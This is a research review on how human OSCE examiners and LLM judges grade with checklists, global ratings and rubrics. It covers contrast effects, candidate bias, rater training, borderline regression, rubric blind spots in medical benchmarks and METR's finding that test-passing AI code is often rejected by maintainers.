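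The evidence for contrast effects in real examinations is mixed. In *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015) examined scores from a British clinical assessment and a Canadian selection interview. Candidates tended to score lower after strong predecessors, and this pattern explained up to 11% of the variance. At Keele, videos that followed stronger candidates averaged slightly higher scores (19.5) than videos that followed weaker ones (18.9), but the difference was not significant.

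The most likely reason is that successive students at Keele weren't very different. The stronger and weaker predecessors differed from the video by only three or four points on average, whereas the experiments put clearly good trainees next to clearly poor ones. The Keele examiners also had prompts written for the station and knew the correct diagnosis in advance. Contrast is probably a serious problem only when candidates of very unequal ability follow one another. A borderline student who follows three excellent ones round the circuit could then lose marks at every station, because each examiner has just seen the same three students.

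### Private standards

With a checklist, whoever wrote the station has already decided what counts, but a global rating leaves much of that decision to the examiner. Global ratings therefore need expert examiners who know what a good performance looks like and roughly agree on it. A standardized patient can learn to tick off twenty questions, but judging whether a doctor's reasoning was sound requires someone capable of the same reasoning.

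Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, though. The experienced examiners Hyde and colleagues interviewed were more willing than the newer ones to depart from their instructions. One said that examiners all have "favourite things" and may give them more weight than the checklist does. Another always rewarded a particular question about the patient's treatment, even if it wasn't on the sheet. A third knew colleagues who would fail any student who didn't ask a depressed patient about suicidal thoughts, but considered this harsh if the student did well otherwise. This examiner and one of those colleagues could both watch the same consultation attentively, and one could pass the student while the other failed them.

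Some examiners also gave credit for things they hadn't seen. One excused a good student's omissions, saying the student would "normally do the other things". Another blamed a weak answer on the lecturer. These assumptions may be correct, but they favour students who have already made a good impression.

*Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing trainees with patients, traces examiners' private standards to their own training and years of practice, and adds that these standards aren't necessarily harmful. An expert in interviewing may notice strengths and faults that other examiners miss, but pay too little attention to the rest of the consultation. A school that forced every examiner to judge identically would lose some of this knowledge, which is part of the reason for using experts.

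### Bias about the candidate

Students from ethnic minorities score lower on average in British medical examinations. One possible reason is bias among examiners, who can see and hear the candidates. Yeates, Woolf and colleagues (2017), in *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias*, point out that earlier research found a similar gap in machine-marked written papers, so examiner bias can't fully explain it. To test for bias directly, they filmed the same scripts with white and British Asian actors and randomly assigned 159 OSCE examiners to different versions.

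In a word-recognition task afterwards, the examiners responded faster to words associated with Asian stereotypes than to neutral words (716 milliseconds against 769). This suggests the stereotype was active in their minds, but it didn't affect their overall ratings, which averaged 3.1 out of 7 for both white and Asian actors. The trial had an 81% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 points, so a large bias is unlikely, at least under these conditions. However, each examiner watched only three videos, and stereotypes may influence people more when they are tired.

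Brown, Khavandi and colleagues did find differences in scores by candidate ethnicity, but in both directions. In their trial, 160 examiners scored videos of white, Asian, black and Chinese candidates. Among failing performances, the black candidate scored a median of 2.5 points below the white one, and the Chinese candidate 1 point below. Among borderline performances, the black and Chinese candidates scored 2 and 3 points above the white one, respectively.

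Brown, Sebastian and colleagues (2025), in *Does candidate race influence simulated patient ratings in standardised assessments*, saw a similar pattern when 163 simulated patients did the rating. They suggest that raters gave minority candidates the benefit of the doubt when unsure how well they had performed. But a single actor represented each minority group, and the two trials may have used the same videos, so the scores could reflect how raters responded to three particular men. None of these trials compared ratings with a checklist, so they can't show whether a checklist would prevent such bias.

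### What training achieves

Examination boards try to narrow the differences between examiners by training them. In frame-of-reference training, examiners score recorded performances, compare their scores with an agreed standard and discuss the gaps. *Rater Training in Medical Education* finds compelling evidence from the behavioural and social sciences that training can improve ratings, but the results with clinical examiners are less impressive.

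*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* summarises a 2014 experiment in which 21 physicians scored videos of 242 students taking a test of physical examination skills. Physicians who had attended a 90-minute workshop were stricter than those who hadn't, but their scores were no closer to an expert panel's. Hyde and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a workshop improved only the raters' confidence. That could be harmful, because a confident examiner may be less inclined to question a mistaken grade.

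Training seems to help newcomers more. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists who had never assessed an OSCE to take online training or study the scoring rubric on their own. The trained group agreed more closely with the correct scores, both right after training and at a later follow-up.

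*Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these trials, involved 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools, all of whom had already trained for OSCEs. Some of them scored videos from their own station and then discussed an expert panel's scores. This had no significant effect on the overall variability of their marks, but it did help examiners whose marks had started out far from the rest. On a borderline performance, these examiners ended up a median of 3.02 points from the group's average on a 27-point scale, compared with 4.70 for similar examiners who hadn't done the exercise. The exercise also roughly doubled the odds that an examiner would correctly fail a performance just below the standard.

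These gains are useful because mistakes do the most damage when they involve outlying examiners or borderline candidates. But training is unlikely to remove private standards, because many of the experienced examiners interviewed knew they were departing from their instructions and thought they had good reason to. Besides training examiners, a school can improve the stations. In *Evidencing improvement in examiner calibration in OSCEs*, Homer and Ababei (2026) measured how well examiners were aligned at each station of a British examination for doctors who qualified abroad, then studied the written materials of the stations with the best and worst alignment.

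### How the two forms produce a pass mark

The GMC and MCC set their pass marks using a method called borderline regression. Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2010) favour it in *How to measure the quality of the OSCE*, a guide based on examinations at Leeds, because it uses every candidate's scores. An alternative is to average the checklist scores of only the candidates graded borderline, but this needs at least 20 of them.

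Suppose ten candidates take a station with a 30-mark checklist. The examiners also give each one a global grade from 0 to 4.

| Global grade | Checklist scores |
| --- | --- |
| 0, clear fail | 11 |
| 1, borderline | 14, 19 |
| 2, clear pass | 15, 20, 22, 24 |
| 3, very good pass | 22, 25 |
| 4, excellent pass | 28 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the averages. The mean grade is 2 and the mean checklist score is 20.
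2. Find the slope of the line that best predicts checklist scores from grades. For each candidate, multiply the grade's distance from 2 by the checklist score's distance from 20, then add up the results to get 48. Divide by the sum of the squared grade distances, which is 12. The slope is 4, so each extra grade goes with four more checklist marks on average.
3. Find where the line starts. It must pass through both averages, so its value at grade 0 is 20 − (4 × 2) = 12. The line is therefore: checklist score = 12 + 4 × grade.
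4. Read off the line at the borderline grade, which is 1. The pass mark is 12 + 4 = 16.

Three candidates fail, with scores of 11, 14 and 15. The candidate who scored 15 fails even though the examiner thought the performance was a clear pass, and one of the two borderline candidates passes with 19.

Because the grades help set the pass mark, errors in global judgement can affect checklist results. Suppose stricter examiners had graded all ten candidates one step lower, ignoring that the scale stops at 0. The line would become 16 + 4 × grade and the pass mark would rise to 20. The candidate with 19 would now fail too, although no one's performance or checklist score had changed. One harsh examiner among many would have much less effect. Extreme checklist scores can also change the line's slope, but when Pell and colleagues removed the outliers from one Leeds examination, the passing score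 rose by less than 0.2%.

### Candidates who pass on one form and fail on the other

Two candidates at the invented station got conflicting results: the one with a clear pass and 15 marks, and the borderline one with 19. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, count such conflicts to find faulty stations. Their example is a Leeds station with scores for 230 students:

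| Checklist result | Graded clear pass or better | Graded borderline or clear fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 166 | 26 |
| Fail | 9 | 29 |

The forms conflict for 35 students, or 15%. If the conflicts were random, they should be about equally common in both directions. McNemar's test checks this by dividing the squared difference between the two counts by their sum: (26 − 9)² ÷ (26 + 9) = 8.3. This is above 3.84, the threshold for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

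The test does not account for the proportion of students affected, so Pell and colleagues devised a second measure. They divide the same squared difference by the number of students times the rate of conflict a school considers reasonable, which they set at 10%. This gives 17² ÷ (230 × 0.10) = 12.6, and they recommend investigating any station that scores 4 or more.

But the measure counts examiners' uncertainty as disagreement with the checklist. All 26 students in the top right of the table had borderline grades. Borderline regression sets the pass mark roughly where a typical borderline student scores, so about half of borderline students should pass. Only nine of the 230 students got plainly contradictory results. A station with many borderline grades will tend to reach the threshold even when examiners and checklist broadly agree. Such a station can still be worth investigating, because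 examiners who can't decide about one student in five may not understand what it is meant to test.

Another Leeds station is a clearer case of disagreement. Twenty-five students failed the checklist although examiners had graded them clear passes, and only eight had the reverse result. Examiners graded just 7% of students borderline, so they had little trouble deciding. Pell and colleagues conclude that the examiners were almost certainly judging different qualities from those on the checklist.

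Over four years, 15–20% of stations at Leeds had a substantial conflict between checklist scores and global ratings, an uneven split of borderline students between passing and failing, or both. This figure comes from one school and depends on thresholds the school's researchers chose. They use these results only as a reason to review the checklist, the examiners' instructions and individual examiners' marks.

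### What a low R² can mean

A simpler check is R², the square of the correlation between grades and checklist scores. At the invented station R² is .75, and Pell and colleagues treat a value above .5 as reasonable. A lower value shows that the grades and checklist scores disagree, but it doesn't show why they do.

Sometimes the checklist is the problem. At a Leeds station on needlestick injuries, R² was .40, and examiners' overall judgements failed some students who had earned many checklist marks. The school had meant to test safe management, but the checklist barely covered it, so weak students could collect marks for routine steps. Staff rewrote both the station and the checklist. At another station with a low R², they merged many small items into fewer, broader ones.

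Inconsistent examiners can also lower R², for example if some grade harshly while ticking the same boxes as everyone else. But an examiner who is harsh on both the checklist and the global grade may leave it almost unchanged. One Leeds station had a respectable R² of .57, yet 46.5% of the variation in its checklist scores was between groups of students who took different circuits. The guide recommends keeping that share below 30% and attributes the excess to differences between harsh and lenient examiners ("hawks and doves").

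The two forms may also measure different abilities, even when both work well. At the chest-pain station, candidate A scored higher on the checklist and candidate B on the global rating. A class of such candidates would produce a negative correlation between the two scores. If the school wants doctors who are both thorough and able to recognise a torn aorta, it should keep both scores. A second examiner could grade the same performances independently to help check whether the global grades reflect a real ability. If the two examiners agree with each other but not with the checklist, they are probably responding to something the checklist leaves out, though that could be a shared bias.

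A study from Saudi Arabia illustrates how hard these explanations are to separate. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, analysed two ten-station OSCEs taken by 93 fourth-year students. At nearly every station, a single examiner filled in a checklist during the performance and gave a five-point overall grade at the end. Khan and Khan sometimes call this grade "domain-based", but it was a single judgement. R² between checklist scores and overall grades ranged from .35 to .87 across stations. Three of the four stations below .5 tested history-taking, where a global grade may capture more than the number of questions asked. But another history-taking station reached .85, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

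The lowest R² came from a physical examination station where students averaged 98%. Scores there varied so little that R² could be low even if both forms were sound. An examiner who has just added up a checklist may simply convert the total into a grade, so high values don't prove quality.

When the two forms disagree, Khan and Khan recommend basing the pass/fail decision mainly on the checklist and using the global grade to help with borderline cases. This assumes that the checklist is more trustworthy, which R² can't show. At the needlestick station in Leeds, the same rule could have passed students whom examiners had good reason to fail.

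## Do AI graders match experts better item by item or overall?

AI graders match experts about equally well whether they judge a rubric's criteria one at a time or all together. It is less clear whether a single overall score would match experts better, because the main comparison of overall and separate scores used different essays for each. Giving graders written criteria often helps, but how much depends on the grader, the task and how subjective each criterion is.

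### LLMs as OSCE examiners

In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025), Geathers, Hicke and colleagues transcribed ten recorded OSCE consultations and had four LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) score the transcripts. The models used the Master Interview Rating Scale, which covers communication skills in 28 items, each scored from one to five. They scored each item separately, with its own prompt. Experts at the University of Connecticut had already agreed on 174 scores for the same consultations.

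The table compares the models' results with what a grader would get by picking scores at random. The random figure is a range when it depends on which scores the experts gave.

| What counts as a match | AI graders | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same score | 27–44% | 20% |
| Within one point | 67–87% | 40–60% |
| Same side of the proficiency line (1–2 or 3–5) | 75–88% | 40–60% |

A grader could get good results like those in the last two rows without reading anything. If it gave every student a 4, it would be within a point of every expert score from 3 to 5 and on the same side of the line as those scores. If the experts scored 80% of the items at 3 or above, this grader would get 80% on both measures.

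GPT-4o usually missed the exact score, but its errors weren't random. It gave almost identical scores when it graded the consultations five times (alpha = .98). Asking the models to list evidence first, or showing them examples, didn't help overall. Picking the best prompting style for each item raised exact agreement to 52% at most, and that figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the styles using the same ten consultations on which they measured agreement.

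Gemini's scores systematically disagreed with the experts' on the two items that required the video, pacing and non-verbal behaviour (alpha = −.47). All four models date from 2024, so current models may well do better.

A much larger study that Geathers and colleagues cite had GPT-4 judge whether the student summarised the patient's medical history, a single yes/no item, in transcripts of 2,027 recorded OSCEs. GPT-4 agreed closely with human graders (kappa = .88). A summary is easy to find in a transcript, and GPT-4 didn't have to decide how good it was.

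*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scores on whole checklists. The researchers recorded 240 practice consultations by 99 sixth-year medical students. GPT-4o-mini marked each item on the station's checklist as met or not, and its totals were compared with human evaluators' totals for 67 of the consultations. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation (which reflects differences in severity as well as in ranking) of .41. It was .85 at stations where the student only talked to a patient and had no documents to interpret. The model read only the transcripts and couldn't see documents such as X-rays, which may explain much of the gap.

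GPT-4o-mini also rated how natural, fluent and coherent the conversations were, but it agreed with people much less on these ratings than on the checklists. Its naturalness ratings correlated at only .08 with theirs. However, the human raters rated just 12 conversations and hardly agreed with one another (the intraclass correlations ranged from −.13 to .13), so the model had no consensus to match. Bonzi and colleagues conclude that the model is more reliable on checklists than on language quality, which fits their data. But the two tasks measured different things, so the results don't show that a global rating of clinical skill would have done worse. The evaluators who filled in the checklists were fellow students, not trained examiners.

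### Physicians disagree about single criteria

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with physician-written criteria, tests itemized grading on a much larger scale. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, gives a separate verdict on each criterion. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians mark a set of answers against 34 common criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Usually two physicians marked each case.

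GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of .709 against the physicians. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria it identifies. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common answer. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only .435, the average of .87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

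The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who each marked a random 77% of criteria as met would disagree 35% of the time (2 × .77 × .23). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore roughly .36 (1 − .225/.354). The standardized patients in Chicago, who recorded whether students had asked particular questions, had a kappa of .75 or higher. HealthBench criteria are also yes/no items, but many require the physician to judge whether something was adequate or appropriate. Three LLMs classified the criteria's wording and labelled about 70% of it as normative, meaning that it calls for a value judgement.

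*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of .707 against physicians, slightly above the .681 among physicians. The judge may still have room to improve. Suppose every case has a correct verdict and each physician independently gets 13% of them wrong. Two physicians would then disagree about 23% of the time (2 × .13 × .87), close to the real figure, while a perfect judge would disagree with each physician only 13% of the time. So a judge that agrees with physicians only about as well as they agree with one another probably makes about as many mistakes as they do. If some cases have no correct verdict, there is less room for improvement.

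Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being harsher than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to differences between physicians and 15.8% to the criterion, which leaves 81.8% unexplained. Examiners' severity had a similarly small effect on checklist scores in the veterinary OSCE, though the comparison is loose because single verdicts are noisier than station scores. With yes/no items, general severity seems to matter little, but examiners still disagree about individual cases.

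Missing information was one identifiable cause of disagreement among physicians. When a conversation lacked context or had an ambiguous question, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a 15% chance to 31%. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but disagree when they have to guess what the patient meant. Missing information still explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

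### Judging criteria together or separately

Unlike an OSCE examiner, an LLM judge can handle each criterion in a separate request. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether this improves accuracy. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper tiers. They gave 5,003 verdicts on chemistry answers, HealthBench replies, learners' essays, chatbot conversations and other material from seven public benchmarks with human scores.

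In one run, the judge received each criterion separately. In the other, it read the whole rubric at once but still returned one verdict per criterion. Both runs used the same criteria and answers, so the experiment nearly isolates the effect of presenting criteria separately, though the models could have changed slightly in the eight days between runs.

| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
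| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric, all material (points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the learners' essays (points) | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that changed when the whole-rubric request was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Cost of separate judging relative to whole-rubric judging | 1.82× | 1.79× | 1.23× |

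Neither method was better overall. Rao and Callison-Burch split the material into nine sets, giving 27 comparisons across the three judges. Accuracy differed significantly in four of these. Judging the whole rubric at once was more accurate in two, and judging items separately was more accurate in the other two. Only the two differences favouring the whole rubric, both on the essays, remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On HealthBench, no judge's accuracy differed by more than half a point between the two methods.

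The two methods often gave different verdicts, though. Repeating an identical request also changed many verdicts, but switching methods changed more. So the choice of method affects which answers get credit, even though it hardly affects how often the judge is right. That could matter to a developer comparing two models whose scores are close.

A halo effect might show in the essays, which came from ELLIPSE, a collection of English learners' writing that human raters scored on six traits. When Luna judged all six traits together, the share of its scores that matched human scores rose from 13% to 31% for syntax and from 12% to 26% for vocabulary, but fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion. Luna was too harsh overall by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, and judging the traits together reduced this to 1.05.

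One possible explanation is that judging everything at once pulled the six scores towards one another. This would raise the scores that had been far too low and might lower the cohesion score, which had been closer to the human one. A halo effect could then improve accuracy by accident. To confirm this, researchers would need more than accuracy figures. They would need to check whether the traits correlate more strongly when the judge scores them together, and whether that correlation is stronger than in the human scores. Some correlation is legitimate, because good writers tend to be good at several things.

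Separate requests don't rule out a halo effect either. A better test would change one quality of an essay, such as its grammar, and check whether the score for another quality changes, as in the Heidelberg experiment with trained students.

### Overall scores and trait scores for essays

Another essay study seems to favour overall scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models, three from the Llama 3.1 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models gave a single overall score to each of 24,728 essays by American school students from the ASAP 2.0 collection. They also scored essays from two collections of learners' writing, rating six traits in 6,482 ELLIPSE essays and three traits in 8,487 DREsS essays.

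The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached .60 on the overall scores, but only .32 on the ELLIPSE traits and .41 on the DREsS traits.

But the two formats never scored the same essays. The collections also had different writers, human raters and scales, any of which could explain the gap. In addition, the model's severity lowers QWK, even if it ranks the essays well. The formula is

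QWK = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of the model's scores + variance of the human scores + bias²),

where bias is the model's average score minus the human average. For grammar on ELLIPSE, the bias was −1.04, so squaring it adds 1.08 to the denominator. The two variances add only 0.77. Removing the bias would raise QWK from .20 to about .49, without changing the order in which the model ranks the essays.

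The published averages and standard deviations allow the same calculation for the other scores. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over subsets of essays. The figures come from the shorter of two prompts Kucia and colleagues tried, which gave only the names of the traits and the scale.

| Llama 3.1 70B, short prompt | Reported QWK | QWK with the bias removed |
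| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score, ASAP 2.0 | .53 | .59 |
| Average of three traits, DREsS | .41 | .46 |
| Average of six traits, ELLIPSE | .32 | .50 |
| ELLIPSE cohesion | .57 | .58 |
| ELLIPSE grammar | .20 | .49 |

Over half of the gap between the overall scores and the ELLIPSE traits therefore comes from severity. Even before the correction, LLMs matched experts about as well on cohesion as on the overall score, so it is hard to argue that they can't judge traits one by one.

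With the best model, a longer prompt containing the full scoring guide raised agreement on overall scores from .53 to .60 but lowered it on the ELLIPSE traits from .32 to .24. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the long trait descriptions gave the model too many competing instructions. But severity again explains much of the drop, because the longer prompt also made the model score the traits more harshly. With that bias removed, the ELLIPSE averages are about .47 for the long prompt and .50 for the short one, so the guide may have done little harm to the model's ranking of the essays.

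Once a school knows the size of a constant bias, it can correct it by adding the same amount to every score. Kucia and colleagues found that the ELLIPSE bias was so large and regular that five human-scored essays were typically enough to detect it, though estimating its size accurately would take more. A human examiner's severity may drift during a session, but an LLM can apply the same bias to thousands of essays.

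### Adding a checklist to an overall judgement

An AI judge can also fill in a checklist before giving its overall verdict, as many OSCE examiners do. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues compared using checklists always, never or only in doubtful cases. They identified doubtful cases by having the judge assess each answer ten times without a checklist and checking how much its verdicts varied. They tested eight judges, from models with about seven billion parameters up to GPT-4o, and six ways of having GPT-4o write the checklists.

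Selective use made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when the judge picked the better of two answers, but in none of the 48 when it scored a single answer from 1 to 5.

Less consistent human scores in the second task may be part of the reason. In the first task, people agreed on the better answer more than 90% of the time. In the second, the correlation between raters' scores was only .35 for easier prompts and .52 for harder ones. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about .62 or .76, so even an excellent judge would often appear wrong. The second task also had only 250 answers, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect.

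Furuhashi and colleagues examined by hand 204 of the checklist items that most reduced agreement with human raters, and considered about 87% of them usable. Many also resembled items that human experts had written for the same prompts. The human raters may have ignored things that their own checklists would have included. If so, an AI grader that follows the checklist faithfully will agree with them less, and it isn't clear that the grader is wrong.

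*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more consistent benefit from rubrics. The researchers took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts and paired each physician-approved answer with an altered version. AI judges of different sizes scored both answers from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric written for that prompt. A judge was right if it gave the approved answer the higher score. The rubric improved accuracy for every judge, and the smaller ones gained most.

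Both groups of judges gave a single overall score, so this experiment tests whether seeing the criteria helps, but not whether giving separate verdicts would help more. The rubrics may also have had an unfair advantage, because an LLM wrote them while seeing a reference answer. If that was the physician-approved answer, the rubrics would contain hints about which answer to prefer. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less but still beat no rubric, so hints can't fully explain the benefit. Gunjal and colleagues then used the scores to train models, and those trained with prompt-specific rubrics generally did better than those trained with plain 1–10 scores.

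Furuhashi and colleagues' results don't neatly fit the idea that weak judges need checklists and strong ones don't. Selective checklists made a significant difference for GPT-4o with all six checklist types. Among the small models, they did so for Gemma 2 9B with all six and for Qwen2.5 7B with five, but never for Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. Weak judges probably benefit most when the checklist contains knowledge they lack. The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* could supply medical facts that a small model didn't know, such as a safe dose, whereas a checklist for a simple writing task mostly restates the prompt, which the judge can already read.

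### Yes/no verdicts or partial credit

Designers of itemized grading must also decide how many levels each verdict should have. HealthBench uses two, met and not met. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a third level for criteria that an answer partly meets. Their benchmark tests AI systems that search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The criteria have weights from −5 for serious faults to +5 for essentials.

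Partial credit matters more for a long report than for a short answer. Suppose a report fully meets six of ten equally weighted criteria and partly meets the other four. A strict yes/no judge would give it 60% and a lenient one 100%. With half a point for each partly met criterion, it gets 80%. Partial credit makes the total depend less on how strict the judge is.

A third level also gives the judge and the expert one more way to disagree. For the OSCE transcripts, the same AI scores matched the experts' 27–44% of the time on five levels and 75–88% when the researchers reduced them to two. The lower agreement doesn't mean that the five-level scores contained less information. A comparison of two-level and three-level verdicts should therefore look at how closely the total scores match the experts' totals, as well as how often the individual verdicts match.

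### Which criteria suit separate verdicts

Across these studies, AI graders did best on criteria that can be checked by finding a particular thing in the text. GPT-4 could detect whether a student had summarised the history, and GPT-4o-mini did well on checklists for ordinary patient interviews. Geathers and colleagues likewise report better results on concrete behaviours than on items that require finer judgement. Their examples fit this pattern less clearly, because all the models did well on whether the student assessed the patient's motivation and badly on whether the student minimised jargon, even though minimising jargon seems at least as concrete. Each item had no more than ten consultations, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

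Grammar is an exception. Errors in an essay are easy to point to, yet grammar was the trait on which Llama 3.1 70B agreed least with people on ELLIPSE. The human raters seem to have forgiven mistakes that didn't obscure the meaning. A judge can find every error and still give the wrong score if nobody has told it how many errors a good essay may contain. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their own judges mostly scored lower than people did, and they similarly suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. They inferred this from the judges' errors and haven't tested it by adding the conventions to the criteria.

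More specific wording can remove some of this guesswork. On one checklist for a calculus problem in the study by Furuhashi and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether the answer had applied the power rule correctly. On a more specific version, it had to decide whether the answer had reached 4x + 5, which even a judge that is poor at calculus can do. Specific checklists worked best for GPT-4o on both tasks, but other judges did better with other types.

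At the chest-pain station, "identifies aortic dissection" and "asks about allergies" would work well as separate checklist items, because the transcript shows whether the student did each one. "Explains the diagnosis clearly" would still require judgment, even as a separate item. Before relying on an AI grader for that item, a school could have two physicians mark the same fifty transcripts. If they often disagreed, the school would need to rewrite the criterion, because the grader would have no agreed standard to match, whether it graded item by item or overall.

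## Which faults escape itemized and holistic AI grading?

Itemized grading misses any fault that no criterion covers, however dangerous. Holistic judges can in principle notice any fault, but in recent tests they often overlooked missing content, and many favoured longer answers, neat formatting or their own model's writing. Both formats miss some faults because the judge can't inspect the evidence or reads the criteria differently from the people who wrote them.

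### Errors that no criterion names

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into medical answers and checked whether the rubric scores fell. The original answers came from OpenAI's o3 model. A second model changed only one thing in each, such as a dose or a diagnosis. An LLM judge then graded both versions against the rubrics of three medical benchmarks, one criterion at a time.

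| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The rubrics probably detected even fewer errors than the first column suggests. An inserted error rarely improves an answer, so most of the cases in the last column must come from the judge's inconsistency. If that inconsistency favours each version equally often, it also explains about 11 of the 31 points in the original's favour on HealthBench, and the rubrics would have detected only about 20% of the errors.

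Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, assessed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of reviews, they thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Every reviewer thought so for wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, such as a blood-pressure target. Yet about 70% of the HealthBench pairs with these two types of error got identical scores, and in the rest the original's advantage was small enough to be chance.

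Rubrics did best when the error changed something the rubric writers had expected to matter. Telling a patient to wait when they needed urgent care lowered the score in 73% of HealthBench pairs. A physician writing criteria for a conversation about chest pain will almost certainly include one about going to hospital, but can't list every wrong dose of every drug a model might mention. The central-line checklist similarly had no item for the number of needle insertions. More criteria help only if they cover the right facts, though a rubric with very few is more likely to have gaps. HealthBench Professional, which had the most ties, averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in the HealthBench sample.

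Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each known type of error. This caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but the judge also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second was to search for evidence on each claim in an answer. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, this flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, because nobody had verified the originals.

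A catch-all criterion can work if the judge has a complete reference to compare the answer with. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had AI judges grade reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud computing systems. The judges could see a full inventory of each system. Twelve of the reports left out a real weakness that the rubric's author hadn't anticipated, and judges using the six hand-written checks for each system caught none of them. Another rubric, which a model had revised after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail, required the report to mention every other real weakness in the inventory. Judges using it caught all 12, including eight the model hadn't seen.

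Then the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review this rubric for ambiguity and gaps. The model deleted the catch-all check for nearly every system, once calling it "vague". The revised rubrics caught three of the 12 omissions in one run and one in another. The check was vague, but only it could catch a weakness nobody had listed. Medical answers are harder, because no inventory lists everything an answer could get wrong.

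### Code that passes every test

Software tests are also a form of itemized grading, and code must usually pass every test to count as correct. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often passing code would be accepted by maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. All but 31 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

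The models' acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rates. But maintainers can be inconsistent too. When they reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets 50%. This narrowed the gap to 24 points. The two gaps imply that a little under 60% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

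The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, though even 16 points is a large gap. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as they rejected the human ones.

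Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which the tests weren't designed to check. They rejected others for breaking something else or not fixing the original problem, so the tests also missed some failures they were meant to catch.

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study, gives more detail on the faults that tests miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 programming tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed, and considered none of them ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed.

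These models are now old. The newest in the larger study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after feedback. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and notes that newer models might give different results.

### Weights that the rubric leaves open

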